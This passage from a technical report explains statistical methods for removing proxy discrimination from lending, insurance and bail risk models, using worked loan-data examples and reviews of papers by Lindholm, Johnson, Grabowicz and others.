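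With a fixed threshold, the two models can lead to different decisions. If the bank lends to anyone with a predicted risk below 14 percent, the unaware model accepts borrowers with high education, whose predicted risk is 12.5 percent. Fit-full, predict-restricted rejects everyone, because its lowest prediction is 15.5 percent. At a threshold of 46 percent, the unaware model rejects borrowers with low education and fit-full, predict-restricted accepts them. At any threshold between 15.5 and 45.5 percent, the decisions are the same. Interest rates and insurance premiums usually depend on the prediction itself, so even a small difference changes what people pay.

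A large enough proxy effect can reverse the sign of a coefficient. Suppose that among borrowers with low education, 15 percent of group A and 35 percent of group B default, and that among those with high education, 10 and 30 percent do. Education lowers the risk by 5 points in both groups, but most borrowers with high education belong to B, the riskier group in this example. With the group shares from the loan data, the unaware model predicts 20 percent for low education and 25 percent for high education, so it ranks borrowers in the wrong order. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Fit-full, predict-restricted predicts 24 percent for low education and 19 percent for high education.

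With several covariates, the two models can rank people differently even if no coefficient changes sign. Suppose an employer in Žliobaitė's society also pays 110 for each year of experience, and that experience is unrelated to both education and ethnicity. One candidate has an extra year of education and another has an extra year of experience. The restricted model adds 100 for the extra year of education, which puts the experienced candidate ahead by 10. The unaware model adds 128, which puts the educated candidate ahead by 18, so an employer with one well-paid post to fill would choose a different person depending on the model.

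Two linear models rank all possible applicants identically only if one model's coefficients are a positive multiple of the other's. For example, if leaving out the attribute raised every coefficient by 10 percent, the scores would spread out but the order would stay the same. A proxy effect usually changes some coefficients more than others, so an employer or bank that selects by rank should compare the people each model selects.

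### Why coefficients can mislead

In the linear models above, a shift in a coefficient reflects a proxy effect, but in other models it may have a different cause. Tschantz gives the example of ridge regression with two identical covariates. Each has a coefficient of 0.5 when the model includes both, and either has a coefficient of 1 when the model includes it alone. An auditor who compared these coefficients could conclude that either covariate was a proxy for the other, depending on which one they left out.

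In logistic regression, leaving out a variable can change a covariate's odds ratio even when the two are completely unrelated, a property called non-collapsibility. The odds ratio is the exponential of the covariate's coefficient, and it is the factor by which the odds of the outcome change when the covariate rises by one unit. The odds are the probability that the outcome happens divided by the probability that it does not.

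*Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) illustrates it with a trial of 40 patients. In one half, 9 of 10 treated patients and 5 of 10 untreated patients died. In the other half, 5 of 10 treated patients and 1 of 10 untreated patients died. The odds ratio is 9 in each half, but 5.4 when the halves are pooled. In this report's terms, treatment is a legitimate covariate and the halves are two protected groups. The covariate and group are unrelated, since each half has ten treated and ten untreated patients.

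The predictions do not have this problem. The unaware model predicts a risk of 70 percent with treatment and 30 percent without it. Averaging the full model's predictions over the two halves gives the same figures, because 90 and 50 average to 70, and 50 and 10 average to 30. So the coefficient changes considerably even though the unaware model contains no proxy effect.

The reason is the S shape of the logistic curve, which is steepest in the middle and flattens towards 0 and 100 percent. The full model has one such curve for each group, and when the groups differ in risk, one curve is shifted sideways from the other. Their average rises more gradually than either curve, so the unaware model fits this average with a smaller coefficient.

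The distortion is often modest. In an example from *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022), omitting a variable that multiplies the odds by ten lowers the odds ratio for treatment from 5 to 4.1. According to *Rothman diagrams* (2025), the change is small unless the omitted variable strongly affects the outcome and the odds ratio is far from 1.

A covariate's effect may also differ between the groups. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) describes this as a much more serious threat than non-collapsibility when analysts compare estimates with and without a variable. A change of scale alone can produce this difference. In the loan data, low education adds 30 percentage points to the risk of default in both groups, but it multiplies the odds by 4 in group A and by 6 in group B. The unaware model's odds ratio is 6.3, and the full model has no single odds ratio to compare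 it with.

Colorado's draft rule recommends logistic regression for decisions to approve or reject an applicant. Its test can therefore flag a variable that is unrelated to race. It can also miss a proxy, because non-collapsibility pulls the unaware coefficient towards zero and a proxy effect may push it away from zero by the same amount. The table shows this with the risks from the 40-patient example. In the second row, the first group makes up 62.5 percent of people with the covariate and 37.5 percent of those without it. In both rows, the two groups are the same size overall.

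| Covariate and group | Odds ratio, full model | Odds ratio, unaware model | Unaware predictions (with, without) | Restricted predictions (with, without) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 9 | 5.4 | 70%, 30% | 70%, 30% |
| Related | 9 | 9 | 75%, 25% | 70%, 30% |

Comparing coefficients would suggest a problem in the first row, where the predictions are identical, but show none in the second, where the unaware model overstates the covariate's effect by 10 percentage points. An auditor should instead calculate both predictions for each person and examine the largest differences, the average difference in each group and the number of people whose decision changes.

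The agreement in the first row depends on averaging the predicted probabilities. If the analyst instead held the attribute at its mean inside the logistic formula, as in a linear model, the restricted predictions would be 75 and 25 percent and would differ from the unaware ones, even though the covariate and group are unrelated.

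## Averaging over the attribute in non-linear models

A linear model keeps the protected attribute in its own term, so the analyst can replace that term with a constant. Many other models have no such term. A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions. A question about sex may follow one about age in one tree and precede one about income in another. A neural network mixes all its inputs in every layer. Even a regression has this problem if it includes interactions, which are products such as sex times age.

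Lindholm and colleagues simulated a health insurer for which no single number can represent the attribute's effect. Women aged 20 to 40 have birth-related claims. Women of all ages have more cancer claims than men, and smokers have more than non-smokers. In the simulation, being a woman adds 0.145 to the expected cost of a 30-year-old smoker but only 0.038 to that of a 60-year-old smoker.

### The algorithm

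The analyst can still change the attribute's value in the data and see how the prediction changes. This works with any model:

1. Fit the full model f(x, s) on the covariates and the attribute.
2. Choose the reference distribution, a fixed share for each group.
3. For each person, predict once for every group, changing only the attribute and leaving the covariates as recorded.
4. Average these predictions, using the reference distribution as weights.

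With two groups and a weight of w on group 1, the prediction is

w × f(x, 1) + (1 − w) × f(x, 0)

The weight w is the same for everyone, whereas in the unaware model the weight is P(s=1 | x), which varies with the covariates. As in a linear model, scoring a new applicant does not require knowing their group.

The table shows the results of applying both sets of weights to the simulated insurer's 30-year-olds. Women make up 45 percent of policyholders, 80 percent of smokers and 30 percent of non-smokers.

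| Expected cost at age 30 | Full model, woman | Full model, man | Unaware model | Fit-full, predict-restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | 0.315 | 0.170 | 0.286 | 0.235 |
| Non-smoker | 0.298 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.219 |

Smoking raises the expected cost by less than 0.02 for either sex. The unaware model charges smokers 0.088 more, mostly because it attributes the cost of births to them. If women made up only 20 percent of smokers, the unaware model would charge 30-year-old smokers less than non-smokers (0.199 against 0.235), but the restricted prices would stay the same.

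Lindholm and colleagues also tested the algorithm on models fitted to data. They simulated 100,000 policyholders and trained one neural network for each of the three types of claim. Averaging the networks' predictions over gender gave prices close to the true ones. Networks trained without gender produced higher prices for smokers for births.

If there are several protected attributes, the analyst needs a prediction for every combination of their values. For a numeric attribute such as age, the analyst can average over the ages in the data.

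A single model may not use the attribute, even when it is included as an input. If another input nearly duplicates it, boosted trees may split on that input instead. The predictions in step 3 are then the same whichever group is entered, and averaging them changes nothing. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* avoids this by fitting a separate function for each group and averaging the functions' predictions with fixed weights, but small groups have little data for fitting their own functions.

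### Averaging predictions instead of the attribute

Entering the attribute's mean and predicting once works in a linear model but can go badly wrong with trees. If the data code group A as 1 and group B as 0, a tree typically separates them at 0.5. With the mean of 0.55 entered for every borrower, the tree treats them all as members of A. In the loan data, the predictions would be 50 percent for low education and 20 percent for high education, instead of 45.5 and 15.5.

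Logistic regression accepts a value of 0.55, but the result still differs from the average risk. Suppose two equally large groups have default risks of 50 and 2 percent at the same covariates. The average is 26 percent, which is also the share of these people who default. The two groups' odds of default are 1 to 1 and 1 to 49. Entering s = 0.5 averages the logarithms of the odds, which gives odds of 1 to 7 and a risk of 12.5 percent.

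The error comes from the S shape of the logistic curve. Entering the attribute's mean gives too low a prediction where both groups' risks are below 50 percent, because the curve bends upwards there, and too high a prediction where both are above 50 percent. Insurance models often predict the logarithm of expected claims, and in these, entering the mean always makes the price too low unless the groups have the same risk.

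The error is small when the groups' risks are similar. In the loan data, a logistic model that reproduces all four default rates gives 14.8 percent instead of 15.5 percent for high education, and is off by less than 0.1 percentage points for low education. If a logistic model has no interactions with the attribute, both calculations rank people in the same order, so the difference matters only for prices and fixed thresholds.

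### What the discrimination-free price guarantees

Lindholm and colleagues define a price as free of direct discrimination if it depends only on the legitimate covariates. To avoid indirect discrimination as well, and so be discrimination-free, it must equal the expected claim in a hypothetical population where the covariates and the attribute are independent, so that smoking would not help predict gender. The averaged price meets this condition with any reference distribution, because its weights do not vary with the covariates.

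This definition needs no causal assumptions, but the price has a causal meaning if we add some. Lindholm and colleagues allow the attribute to influence the covariates, and both to influence claims, but assume that no unrecorded factor affects more than one of the three. If the weights are the population shares, the price then equals the average claim that would result if someone could set every policyholder's covariates to x. The assumption would fail if, for example, stress led people both to smoke and to fall ill. The price would still count as discrimination-free, but it would no longer measure the effect of smoking on claims.

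The guarantee also holds when the full model is inaccurate. To show this, Lindholm and colleagues replaced the neural networks with a simpler regression that had no interaction between age and gender, so it could not limit birth costs to women aged 20 to 40. The resulting prices were inaccurate but did not depend on gender. The unaware version still overcharged smokers.

That is a weak guarantee, because a full model that ignored gender would meet it too. It would predict the same price for women and men, so their average would be the unaware price. A model that underestimates the effect of gender removes only part of the proxy effect, as happens in a linear regression that penalises the gender coefficient. How much of the proxy effect the method removes therefore depends on how accurately the full model estimates the differences between groups.

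### Interventional mixtures

Grabowicz and colleagues arrived at the same formula with a different aim, which was to remove the attribute's influence on the prediction while preserving that of the covariates. They measure a covariate's influence by changing its value and averaging the change in the prediction over the population's mix of groups. Their marginal interventional mixture, which averages the full model's predictions over the groups' population shares, preserves this influence exactly because the difference between two averaged predictions equals the average of the full model's differences.

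They proved a similar result for Shapley values, a common way of dividing a prediction among its inputs. That proof requires the model to be a smooth function, so it does not cover boosted trees.

To interpret these influences as real-world causes, Grabowicz and colleagues assume that there are no unmeasured confounders and that the covariates and the attribute influence the outcome, not the reverse. The second assumption fails if a bank records credit scores after some borrowers have defaulted and default affects the score. If group membership also affects the score, the full model may show a link between group and default among borrowers with the same score, even though no such link exists in the population. Averaging would then correct for a nonexistent effect and distort the weight of the credit score.

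*Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* replaces the population shares with optimised weights. Its method, the optimal interventional mixture, first fits the full model, then holds it fixed and finds the weights that minimise the error on the training data. For squared error and the usual classification loss, every local minimum is a global one, so standard software can find the best weights.

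The paper's main proof assumes that each past discriminatory decision was the sum of a fair part that depends on the covariates, an amount that depends only on the person's group, and random noise. If the full model has the right form and there is enough data, the optimal mixture recovers the fair part up to a constant. The marginal mixture does the same when the loss is squared error. The constant remains unknown because the data cannot show which group's level was the fair one.

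### Choosing the reference distribution

The reference distribution affects more than the constant when the difference between the groups varies with the covariates. Suppose that in both groups 20 percent of borrowers with high education default, and that the rest of the loan data stays the same. The groups' default rates now differ by 10 percentage points among borrowers with low education and are equal among those with high education. Of the 1,000 borrowers, 365 default. The table compares several predictions for the changed data, in percent.

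| Prediction | Weight on group A | Low education | High education | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares | 55 | 45.5 | 20 | 35.3 |
| Optimised weights | 75 | 47.5 | 20 | 36.5 |
| Group B's model for everyone | 0 | 40 | 20 | 32 |
| Most favourable prediction | 0 | 40 | 20 | 32 |
| Unaware model | 75 or 25, by education | 47.5 | 20 | 36.5 |

*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes population shares as the most natural choice. They are easy to explain, and nobody can adjust them to favour a particular result, but they depend on who is in the data. If women made up 60 percent of one insurer's customers and 40 percent of another's, the two insurers would charge identical people different prices, even if they used the same full model.

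In this example, optimising the weights reproduces the unaware model exactly, and the whole proxy effect returns. The unaware model is the most accurate prediction possible from the covariates alone, so the best-fitting weights are those that bring the averaged prediction closest to it. The proof for the optimal mixture does not cover this case, because the difference between the groups depends on education.

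The third row corresponds to what Yang and Dobbie call the "minorities-as-whites" algorithm. The analyst fits the model on white people only and uses it to predict for everyone. This is the same as giving white people a weight of 100 percent in a full model that estimates every effect separately by race. The method does not use minority outcomes, which is an advantage if past discrimination distorted them, but it loses everything those outcomes could show about how the covariates predict for minorities. Its predictions also add up to less than the actual total, with an average of 32 percent in the table.

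Grabowicz and colleagues criticise a related causal method for using a single reference value. They argue that the choice is arbitrary, that an attribute with many values has no obvious reference, and that accuracy suffers. In a linear model, replacing the attribute's mean with a single reference value shifts every prediction by the same amount and increases the mean squared error by the square of that shift. In the original loan data, using B as the reference lowers every prediction by 5.5 points but raises the error only from 0.194 to 0.197.

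A lender could also give each applicant the most favourable prediction that the full model makes for any group, so nobody would get a worse prediction than in the full model. In the changed loan data, this matches group B's model because B never has the higher risk. If A had the lower risk among borrowers with high education, the lender would use B's prediction for low education and A's for high education. The weights would then vary with education, but they would not depend on how common each group is at each level, so the lender would not be guessing the applicant's group.

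For given covariates, Lindholm and colleagues use the lowest and highest predictions across values of the protected attribute as limits. Every reference distribution gives a result within these limits, and so does the unaware model. The distance between the limits shows how much the choice of reference distribution could change a person's prediction. In the changed loan data, this distance is 10 points for low education and zero for high education.

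### Restoring the total

Using population shares as weights, the bank in the changed example expects 353 defaults and gets 365. The shortfall of 12 is entirely among borrowers with low education. Group A makes up 75 percent of these borrowers, but the calculation gives it a weight of 55 percent. Averages over population shares are too low when a group is most common at the covariate values where membership raises the risk most. They match the total if the difference between the groups is the same at all covariate values, as in a linear model without interactions, or if the covariates and the attribute are independent.

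The same thing happens in Lindholm and colleagues' smoking example, where policyholders made 112 claims and the averaged prices cover 110.8. They propose three corrections, which have the following effects in the changed loan data:

- **Add the same amount to every prediction.** Adding 1.2 points gives 46.7 percent for low education and 21.2 percent for high education. If the correction is negative, some insurance prices could fall below zero.
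- **Multiply every prediction by the same factor.** Multiplying by 36.5/35.3 gives 47.0 and 20.7 percent.
- **Change the reference distribution.** A weight of 75 percent on group A gives 47.5 and 20 percent.

Correcting the total by adding a constant to every prediction or multiplying every prediction by the same factor raises the predictions for borrowers with high education, even though the shortfall arises only among those with low education. Changing the weights avoids this, but in this example it reproduces the unaware model. The result is usually less extreme. In the smoking example, raising the weight on women from 44.8 to 48.3 percent restores the total. The model then predicts 1.7 more claims per 100 policyholders for smokers than for non-smokers, compared with 1.6 before the correction and 5.3 in the unaware model.

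A formula shows how these weights are related when there are two groups. Let g(x) = f(x, 1) − f(x, 0) be the difference between the groups at covariates x. The weight on group 1 is

w = average of [g(x)ᵏ × P(s=1 | x)] / average of g(x)ᵏ

Setting k = 0 gives the population share, k = 1 gives the weight that restores the total, and k = 2 gives the weight that minimises squared error. In the smoking example, the corresponding weights on women are 44.8, 48.3 and 52.2 percent. Higher values of k give more influence to people for whom the attribute makes a large difference. In the changed loan data, g(x) is zero for high education, so when k is 1 or 2 only borrowers with low education affect the weight, and 75 percent of them belong to A.

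Sometimes no reference distribution can make the mean prediction match the overall default rate. Suppose that among borrowers with high education, 10 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B default. The overall default rate is then 35.5 percent, but the mean of the averaged predictions ranges only from 32 percent, with all the weight on B, to 34 percent, with all the weight on A. The bank would have to adjust the predictions by addition or multiplication instead.

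With more than two groups, many reference distributions may give the right total. Lindholm and colleagues choose the one closest to the population shares in relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the uncorrected prices are too low overall, this choice moves weight towards groups with higher average predictions. Prices then tend to rise most for people whose predictions depend most on the attribute.

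Lindholm and colleagues argue that an insurer may use protected attributes to estimate its total costs, because discrimination can arise only when the insurer divides those costs among customers. The correction may also matter little, since the averaged prices in their simulated health insurer were only 0.2 percent too low.

### When a profile occurs in only one group

Averaging requires a prediction for each group at every combination of covariates. Overlap is the condition that both groups occur at each combination. Lindholm and colleagues show how it can fail, using the example of an insurer that records the type of college its customers attended. No man has a degree from a girls' college, so the insurer cannot learn from its data what such a man would claim. It could put all the weight on women, but that stops working if other customers attended a boys' college.

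Lindholm and colleagues prove that a price without indirect discrimination exists if there is a hypothetical population in which the covariates and the attribute are independent, and every combination of them found there also occurs in the real population. An insurer whose covariates don't meet this condition can drop the covariate that causes the problem. Merging that covariate's categories, for instance by recording only that someone has a college degree, keeps more information.

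Software usually returns a prediction without warning even when a combination is missing from the data, and the result depends on the type of model. Suppose only members of A hold a vocational certificate, 45 percent of these holders default, and A's default rate is 10 points above B's at every other level of education. A linear model without interactions assumes the same 10-point gap for certificate holders, predicts 35 percent for B, and averages the two to 40.5 percent. A tree has no members of B to separate from A at this level, so it may predict 45 percent for both groups, in which case the average is also 45 percent and the direct effect remains in the prediction. The bank's data cannot show which average is right, because they include no members of B with the certificate.

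Lindholm and colleagues accept that assuming a constant difference or ratio between groups can be justified, but point out that nobody can verify the assumption without a comparison group. For numeric covariates such as age, extending the pattern from nearby values is often reasonable.

Small numbers cause a milder version of the problem. If a profile occurs among 500 members of A and five of B, the unaware model gives B's outcomes a weight of about 1 percent. Averaging with the loan data's population shares raises that weight to 45 percent. A default rate of 40 percent estimated from five people has a standard error of 22 points, which adds about 10 points of uncertainty to the prediction for everyone with that profile. A flexible model can reduce this uncertainty by using data from similar profiles, but this assumes that they are in fact similar.

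With few covariates, the analyst can find such profiles by counting the members of each group in every category. With many, it is more practical to fit a model that predicts the attribute from the covariates. Predicted probabilities close to 0 or 1 mark people for whom the data contain few comparable members of another group. The covariates are also the strongest proxies for group membership for these people, so the unaware model's proxy effect can be large where it is hardest to estimate.

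### The discrimination-insensitive premium

*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* uses a different definition, under which a price is free of discrimination if it does not respond to a small change in the values of the protected attribute. For each set of covariates, the method looks for the probability distribution that meets this requirement, leaves the expected loss unchanged, and is otherwise as close as possible to the real one. The insurer then calculates its price from that distribution.

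Unlike Lindholm and colleagues' price, the discrimination-insensitive premium keeps the expected loss unchanged. The unaware model predicts the expected loss for people with given covariates, so if an insurer charges only that loss and a suitable distribution exists, the premium equals the unaware price, including its proxy effect. The paper keeps the expected loss unchanged to prevent customers with some covariates from subsidising others, and leaves indirect discrimination to future research.

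The method can change the price when an insurer also charges for the risk of unusually large losses. In the paper's examples, the premium is the expected loss plus 0.2 times the average loss in the worst 10 percent of cases. In a simulated portfolio of 500,000 car insurance policies, the protected attributes were gender and marital status, and the premium's total sensitivity to them was 3.07 before the adjustment and zero after it.

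With many protected attributes, there may be no distribution that removes all the sensitivities at once. In that case, the paper finds a separate distribution for each attribute and combines them into a compromise. In the car insurance example, the compromise reduced the total sensitivity to 1.64.

The sensitivity also depends on how the analyst codes the groups, because the method multiplies the code by a number slightly above 1. The paper codes women as −1 and men as 1, so both values change, but with codes of 0 and 1 only the 1 would change. In a linear model where the attribute has an effect, the sensitivity could then reach zero only if the group coded 1 had a probability of zero.

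The paper plots its premium against one that it calls "discrimination-free" and attributes to Lindholm and colleagues. But its formula for this second premium weights each group by its share among people with the same covariates, whereas Lindholm and colleagues use the same weights for everyone. The plot therefore does not show how far the new premium is from theirs.

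## Deciding which covariates are legitimate

Fit-full, predict-restricted corrects each covariate's weight but leaves the covariate itself unchanged. In the loan data, it removes only 2.4 points of the unaware model's 17-point group gap. The remaining 14.6 points come from A's lower education, so whether the bank classifies education as legitimate affects the gap about six times as much as the proxy effect does.

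Prior arrests raise the same problem in models that predict missed court dates. Suppose police stop members of one group more often, so that group has more arrests for the same conduct. Fitting with race gives an arrest the weight it has among people of the same race. But it does not separate out the arrests that result from the extra stops, so the prediction counts them in full. In Yang and Dobbie's invented example, 80 percent of Black defendants and 30 percent of white defendants have a criminal history. Within either race, a criminal history adds 54 points to the predicted risk. The difference in recorded history accounts for all of the 27-point gap that remains after the proxy effect is removed.

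### Two readings of equal opportunity

Johnson and colleagues base their two ways of treating covariates on political philosophy. Formal equality of opportunity requires that anyone can apply for a benefit and that it goes to the applicants with the most merit, which for a loan means those with the lowest risk. Substantive equality of opportunity also requires that everyone has a genuine chance to acquire merit. In a caste society where only upper-caste parents have the time and money to educate their children, open competition could meet the formal standard but not the substantive one.

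Whether a covariate is legitimate or suspect depends on why it is associated with the protected attribute. If education differs between groups because some communities encourage it more than others, Johnson and colleagues call the association benign and education legitimate. They add that ignoring such differences would raise questions about parents' right to bring up their children as they choose. If education differs because universities used to turn away members of one group, the association is prejudicial and education is suspect.

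Whether a covariate is legitimate can depend on the country. Johnson and colleagues contrast Finland, whose school system aims to give every child the same access to education, with the United States, where schools differ widely in quality. A bank might reasonably treat education as legitimate in Finland and as suspect in the United States.

### Removing the group difference from a suspect covariate

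Under formal equality, the bank predicts from a + bx with the attribute held at its mean, as in the linear procedure above. For a suspect covariate w, it first regresses w on the attribute:

w = l + ms + residual

It then predicts from the residual alone:

prediction = average outcome + k × (w − l − ms)

Here k is the coefficient of w in the full model, and l + ms is the average of w in the person's group. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, k is also the coefficient that the bank would use if w were legitimate. Both versions therefore give education the same weight, but the formal version measures education relative to the average of all borrowers, while the substantive version measures it relative to the average of the borrower's own group.

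In the loan data, k is −0.30, the overall default rate is 0.335, and average education is 0.182 in group A and 0.667 in group B. The predictions are:

- **Low education, A:** 0.335 − 0.30 × (0 − 0.182) = 0.39
- **Low education, B:** 0.335 − 0.30 × (0 − 0.667) = 0.535
- **High education, A:** 0.335 − 0.30 × (1 − 0.182) = 0.09
- **High education, B:** 0.335 − 0.30 × (1 − 0.667) = 0.235

The table compares them, in percent, with the actual default rates and with the predictions when education is legitimate.

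| | Low education, A | Low education, B | High education, A | High education, B | Average, A | Average, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual default rate | 50 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 44.5 | 20 |
| Education legitimate | 45.5 | 45.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 40 | 25.5 |
| Education suspect | 39 | 53.5 | 9 | 23.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 |

The two groups now have the same average prediction. But at each level of education, the prediction for A is 14.5 points lower than for B, although members of A default 10 points more often. Subtracting the group averages removes the gap between the groups' average predictions and creates one of the same size, in the opposite direction, between people with the same education.

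Unlike fit-full, predict-restricted, this calculation requires the bank to know each applicant's group.

Equal average predictions do not lead to equal lending. If the bank has money for 400 loans, it lends to the same 400 borrowers with high education under both versions, and they make up 18 percent of group A and 67 percent of group B. If it has money for only 100 loans, it gives all of them to group A under the substantive version and can expect 20 defaults. The formal version does not distinguish between borrowers with high education, so the bank could draw lots among them and expect 12.5 defaults.

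### A fault or the intended correction

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions look counter-intuitive and seem to discriminate against B. They argue that the predictions make sense only if one believes that social structures caused the difference in education. On that view, a highly educated member of A has overcome more than a highly educated member of B, and the prediction rewards their distance from their group's average. That distance is 0.82 for A and 0.33 for B.

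They compare this with American universities that judge applicants against others from the same region. Average scores on the SAT, a standardised admissions test, differ by more than 17 percent between the highest- and lowest-scoring states, partly because of differences in school budgets and test preparation.

The comparison supports the correction better for admissions than for lending. A university may believe that a score from a poorly funded school understates what the student will achieve. If so, students from such schools should later do better than others with the same score, and a full model would show a direct effect in their favour. In the loan data, the direct effect is unfavourable to members of A. A prediction of 39 percent is wrong as a forecast for members of A with low education, half of whom default. It can still be defended as a rule for sharing out loans, but then someone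 has to bear the cost. A bank that priced loans by these predictions would understate the risk of every member of A by 11 points and overstate that of every member of B by 13.5.

Classing education as suspect is also hard to reconcile with one of Johnson and colleagues' assumptions. They assume that a suspect covariate would have no direct effect on the outcome if the bank knew all the legitimate facts, and only stands in for facts the bank is missing. An address fits this description, because it does not itself affect whether a borrower repays but may indicate education that the bank has not recorded. Education fits less well, because it plausibly raises a borrower's income and so their ability to repay, even if discrimination explains why one group has less of it.

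The correction is also crude, because it treats everyone in a group alike. A member of B who grew up poor and left school early gets the highest predicted risk, 53.5 percent. Johnson and colleagues accept that the result is only an approximation unless every member of one group was disadvantaged and every member of the other was not. A more direct measure of disadvantage, such as the funding of the borrower's school, would target the correction better.

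They suggest the choice may depend on who is lending. A private bank could argue for the formal version because it has no power over discrimination in schools. A state-owned bank might accept a lower profit, and the difference in expected profit would measure the cost of the policy.

If a lender has to equalise the groups' average predictions, the substantive version is at least more accurate than predicting 33.5 percent for everyone. Its mean squared error is 0.206, compared with 0.223 for the single prediction and 0.194 for the formal version. According to Johnson and colleagues, earlier fairness methods similarly reversed the order of the groups, but nobody noticed because the methods' designers reported scores for whole groups rather than comparing individual predictions.

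### Models with both kinds of covariate

Most lenders would have some covariates of each kind. Johnson and colleagues give a three-step procedure for this case, which is simplest to write with a centred attribute:

1. **Fit the total model**, y = a + bx + kw + cs.
2. **Estimate each suspect covariate without the attribute's influence.** Fit w = p + qx + rs, then drop rs. This is fit-full, predict-restricted with w as the outcome, and it gives the estimate p + qx.
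3. **Predict** from a + bx + k × (the estimate from step 2 + the residual from the same regression).

The residual is w − p − qx − rs, so adding it to the estimate leaves w − rs. The whole procedure therefore reduces to

prediction = a + bx + k(w − rs)

This adjustment removes only the part of the group difference in w that the legitimate covariates do not explain. Suppose w indicates whether someone lives in a poor district, and 70 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B do. If the groups' difference in education explains 10 of the 40 percentage points between them, 30 remain, and the coefficient r is 0.30. If living in the district adds 10 points to the predicted risk, a member of A gets a prediction 3 points (0.30 × 10) lower than a member of B with the same education and address.

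Johnson and colleagues also describe a shorter method, which regresses w on the attribute alone and treats the residual as a legitimate covariate. They present it as another way to construct the same estimates, but it subtracts all 40 points, so the difference between the two applicants becomes 4 points. The results match only if the legitimate covariates explain none of the group difference in w.

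They class an interaction, the product of a protected attribute and a legitimate covariate, as legitimate. Using that product in full would make the prediction depend on the applicant's group again, so an analyst who wants the same prediction for applicants with the same covariates should average over the attribute instead.

### Disagreement over the sorting

Pope and Sydnor sort variables into three categories: socially acceptable, contentious and socially unacceptable. They class race and gender as unacceptable, and zip codes and credit scores as contentious. Their method treats acceptable and contentious variables alike, so moving a variable between those two categories doesn't change anyone's prediction.

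Altenburger and Ho tested this method on restaurant inspections in *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*. They object that people can strongly disagree about which variables are acceptable, and that many that seem acceptable are highly correlated with race. Yang and Dobbie agree, and instead sort inputs statistically, by whether they are protected, correlated with a protected characteristic, or uncorrelated with one.

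The objection is a good reason not to ban contentious variables while assuming that acceptable ones carry no racial information. It is less of a problem for Pope and Sydnor's calculation, which removes the proxy effect from both kinds of variable. It matters most for Johnson and colleagues' scheme, where moving education from legitimate to suspect lowers the prediction for every member of A by 6.5 points and raises it for every member of B by 8.

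Yang and Dobbie's categories also require a moral judgment about which inputs are legitimate. Their main algorithm uses every correlated input in full, which in effect treats all of them as legitimate. They offer the minorities-as-whites algorithm partly for cases where biased policing has distorted minority records. In their invented example, this algorithm raises the weight of a criminal history from 54 to 67 points and widens the gap between Black and white defendants from 27 to 33 points. It estimates the weight from data on white defendants but still applies it to the distorted records.

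A variable can be both a reasonable predictor of risk and a proxy for race, as *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) notes when it examines COMPAS, a risk score used in American criminal justice. Including race when fitting the model separates these two roles. An analyst can still justify almost any group gap by calling enough variables legitimate, and the paper warns that comparing people with equal legitimate covariates becomes superficial if the list is too long.

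The word "proxy" has no settled meaning. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* gives zip code, income and prior arrests as common examples but says the definition is far from obvious. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) divides existing definitions into statistical, explanatory and intentional ones.

On one statistical definition, a variable is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. Hellman gives the example of a life insurer that is barred from using genetic information but uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. If the insurer could include the genetic information when fitting the model, membership would get a weight of about zero, so nobody would have to decide whether it is a legitimate covariate.

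Zip code is harder to classify. It reflects wealth and income as well as race, so it would keep much of its weight in a model that included race. Under an explanatory definition, it is still a proxy if past injustice explains its correlation with race, which takes historical evidence to establish. Johnson and colleagues mean something close to this by a suspect covariate.

Under an intentional definition, a variable is a proxy only if someone uses it in order to select people by the protected attribute. In 1979, the US Supreme Court applied this approach to a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans, 97.7 percent of whom were men. A regression cannot reveal such an intention. Hellman concludes that the choice of definition depends on disputed views about what discrimination is and why some traits deserve protection.

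One option is to let the law decide which covariates are legitimate. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* treats a covariate's association with the attribute as fair if the law accepts it for the decision in question. Its example is a promotion exam that the Supreme Court allowed even though the results were associated with race. But the law is often unsettled. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) finds no clear legal test for variables that stand in for protected classes, and suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on proxy power.

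### Which causal paths the method cuts

A causal graph uses arrows to show the assumed causes of each variable. If the protected attribute influences both legitimate and suspect covariates, it can affect the prediction directly, through the legitimate covariates, or through the suspect ones. Fit-full, predict-restricted cuts the direct path. Removing the group difference from suspect covariates is meant to cut the path through them too, while the path through legitimate covariates stays open.

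*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a covariate "resolving" if the attribute influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. It requires every path from the attribute to the prediction to pass through a resolving variable. Its example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments, although their rate within departments was slightly higher. Treating the choice of department as resolving clears the university of discrimination, but someone who thinks schools steered girls away from certain subjects would disagree with treating it that way.

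In a linear example from Kilbertus and colleagues, a covariate w depends on both the attribute s and a resolving variable x. To meet this requirement, the prediction has to use w − rs, where r is the direct effect of s on w. Johnson and colleagues' three-step procedure gives a result of the same form. The shorter route does not meet the requirement because it removes too much. If group membership affects education and education affects where people live, the shorter route also removes the accepted effect of group membership on address through education.

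Kilbertus and colleagues also show that the predictor needs the attribute as an input to make this adjustment. Without the attribute, the only systematic solution in their example is to give w no weight, which also discards the accepted influence.

Checking paths does not detect a proxy effect, however. The unaware model of the loan data uses only education, so it passes if education is resolving, even though it gives education 5 points too much weight. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* criticises causal definitions for this reason. If nothing limits the influence that can pass along an accepted path, a lender can use that path for redlining. The paper therefore also requires a covariate associated with the attribute to have the same influence on decisions as it would in a process without discrimination.

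### Why a regression coefficient need not be a causal effect

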